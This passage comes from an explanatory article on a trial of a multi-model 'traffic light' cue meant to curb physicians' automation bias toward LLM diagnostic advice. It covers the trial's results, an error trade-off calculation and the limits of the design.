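Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning against an expert marking scheme. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). In the same research group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed recommendations had lowered 44 physicians' scores by 14.0 points. If the two trials are comparable, the cues recovered roughly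 half of that loss.

The aim was to reduce uncritical acceptance of the model's output, according to the trial registry site ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The trial's abstract gives only a single difference in scores, so it doesn't show how much the cues helped with flawed recommendations or whether they did harm with correct ones. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The score measures the quality of reasoning, which is related to accuracy but is not the share of correct diagnoses.

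The traffic light gives no reason for or against a diagnosis, so it is not strictly an explanation. Its advantage over the other designs is that its signal can differ between right and wrong advice. A general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes is the same for every patient, and Kıyak and colleagues concluded that such reminders fail. Three other models can at least flag a recommendation that differs from their own.

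The trade-off calculation shows that the light's benefit depends on how rarely it warns against right advice. Suppose its warnings lead physicians to correct 60% of the wrong recommendations and wrongly reject 5% of the right ones. The ratio of these rates is 12, so the light would reduce errors with any AI that is right in less than about 92% of cases. If physicians wrongly rejected only 2% of the right recommendations, the limit would be about 97%.

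The trial's design favoured the cues in two ways. Half of the recommendations were flawed, so the cues only had to help more on a flawed recommendation than they hurt on a correct one. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and three independent models would probably detect many of them. When a leading model makes a mistake of its own, the others may well make it too, perhaps because the case is misleading or because they were trained on similar texts. The light could then be green for wrong advice, and physicians might trust that advice more than they would without a light.
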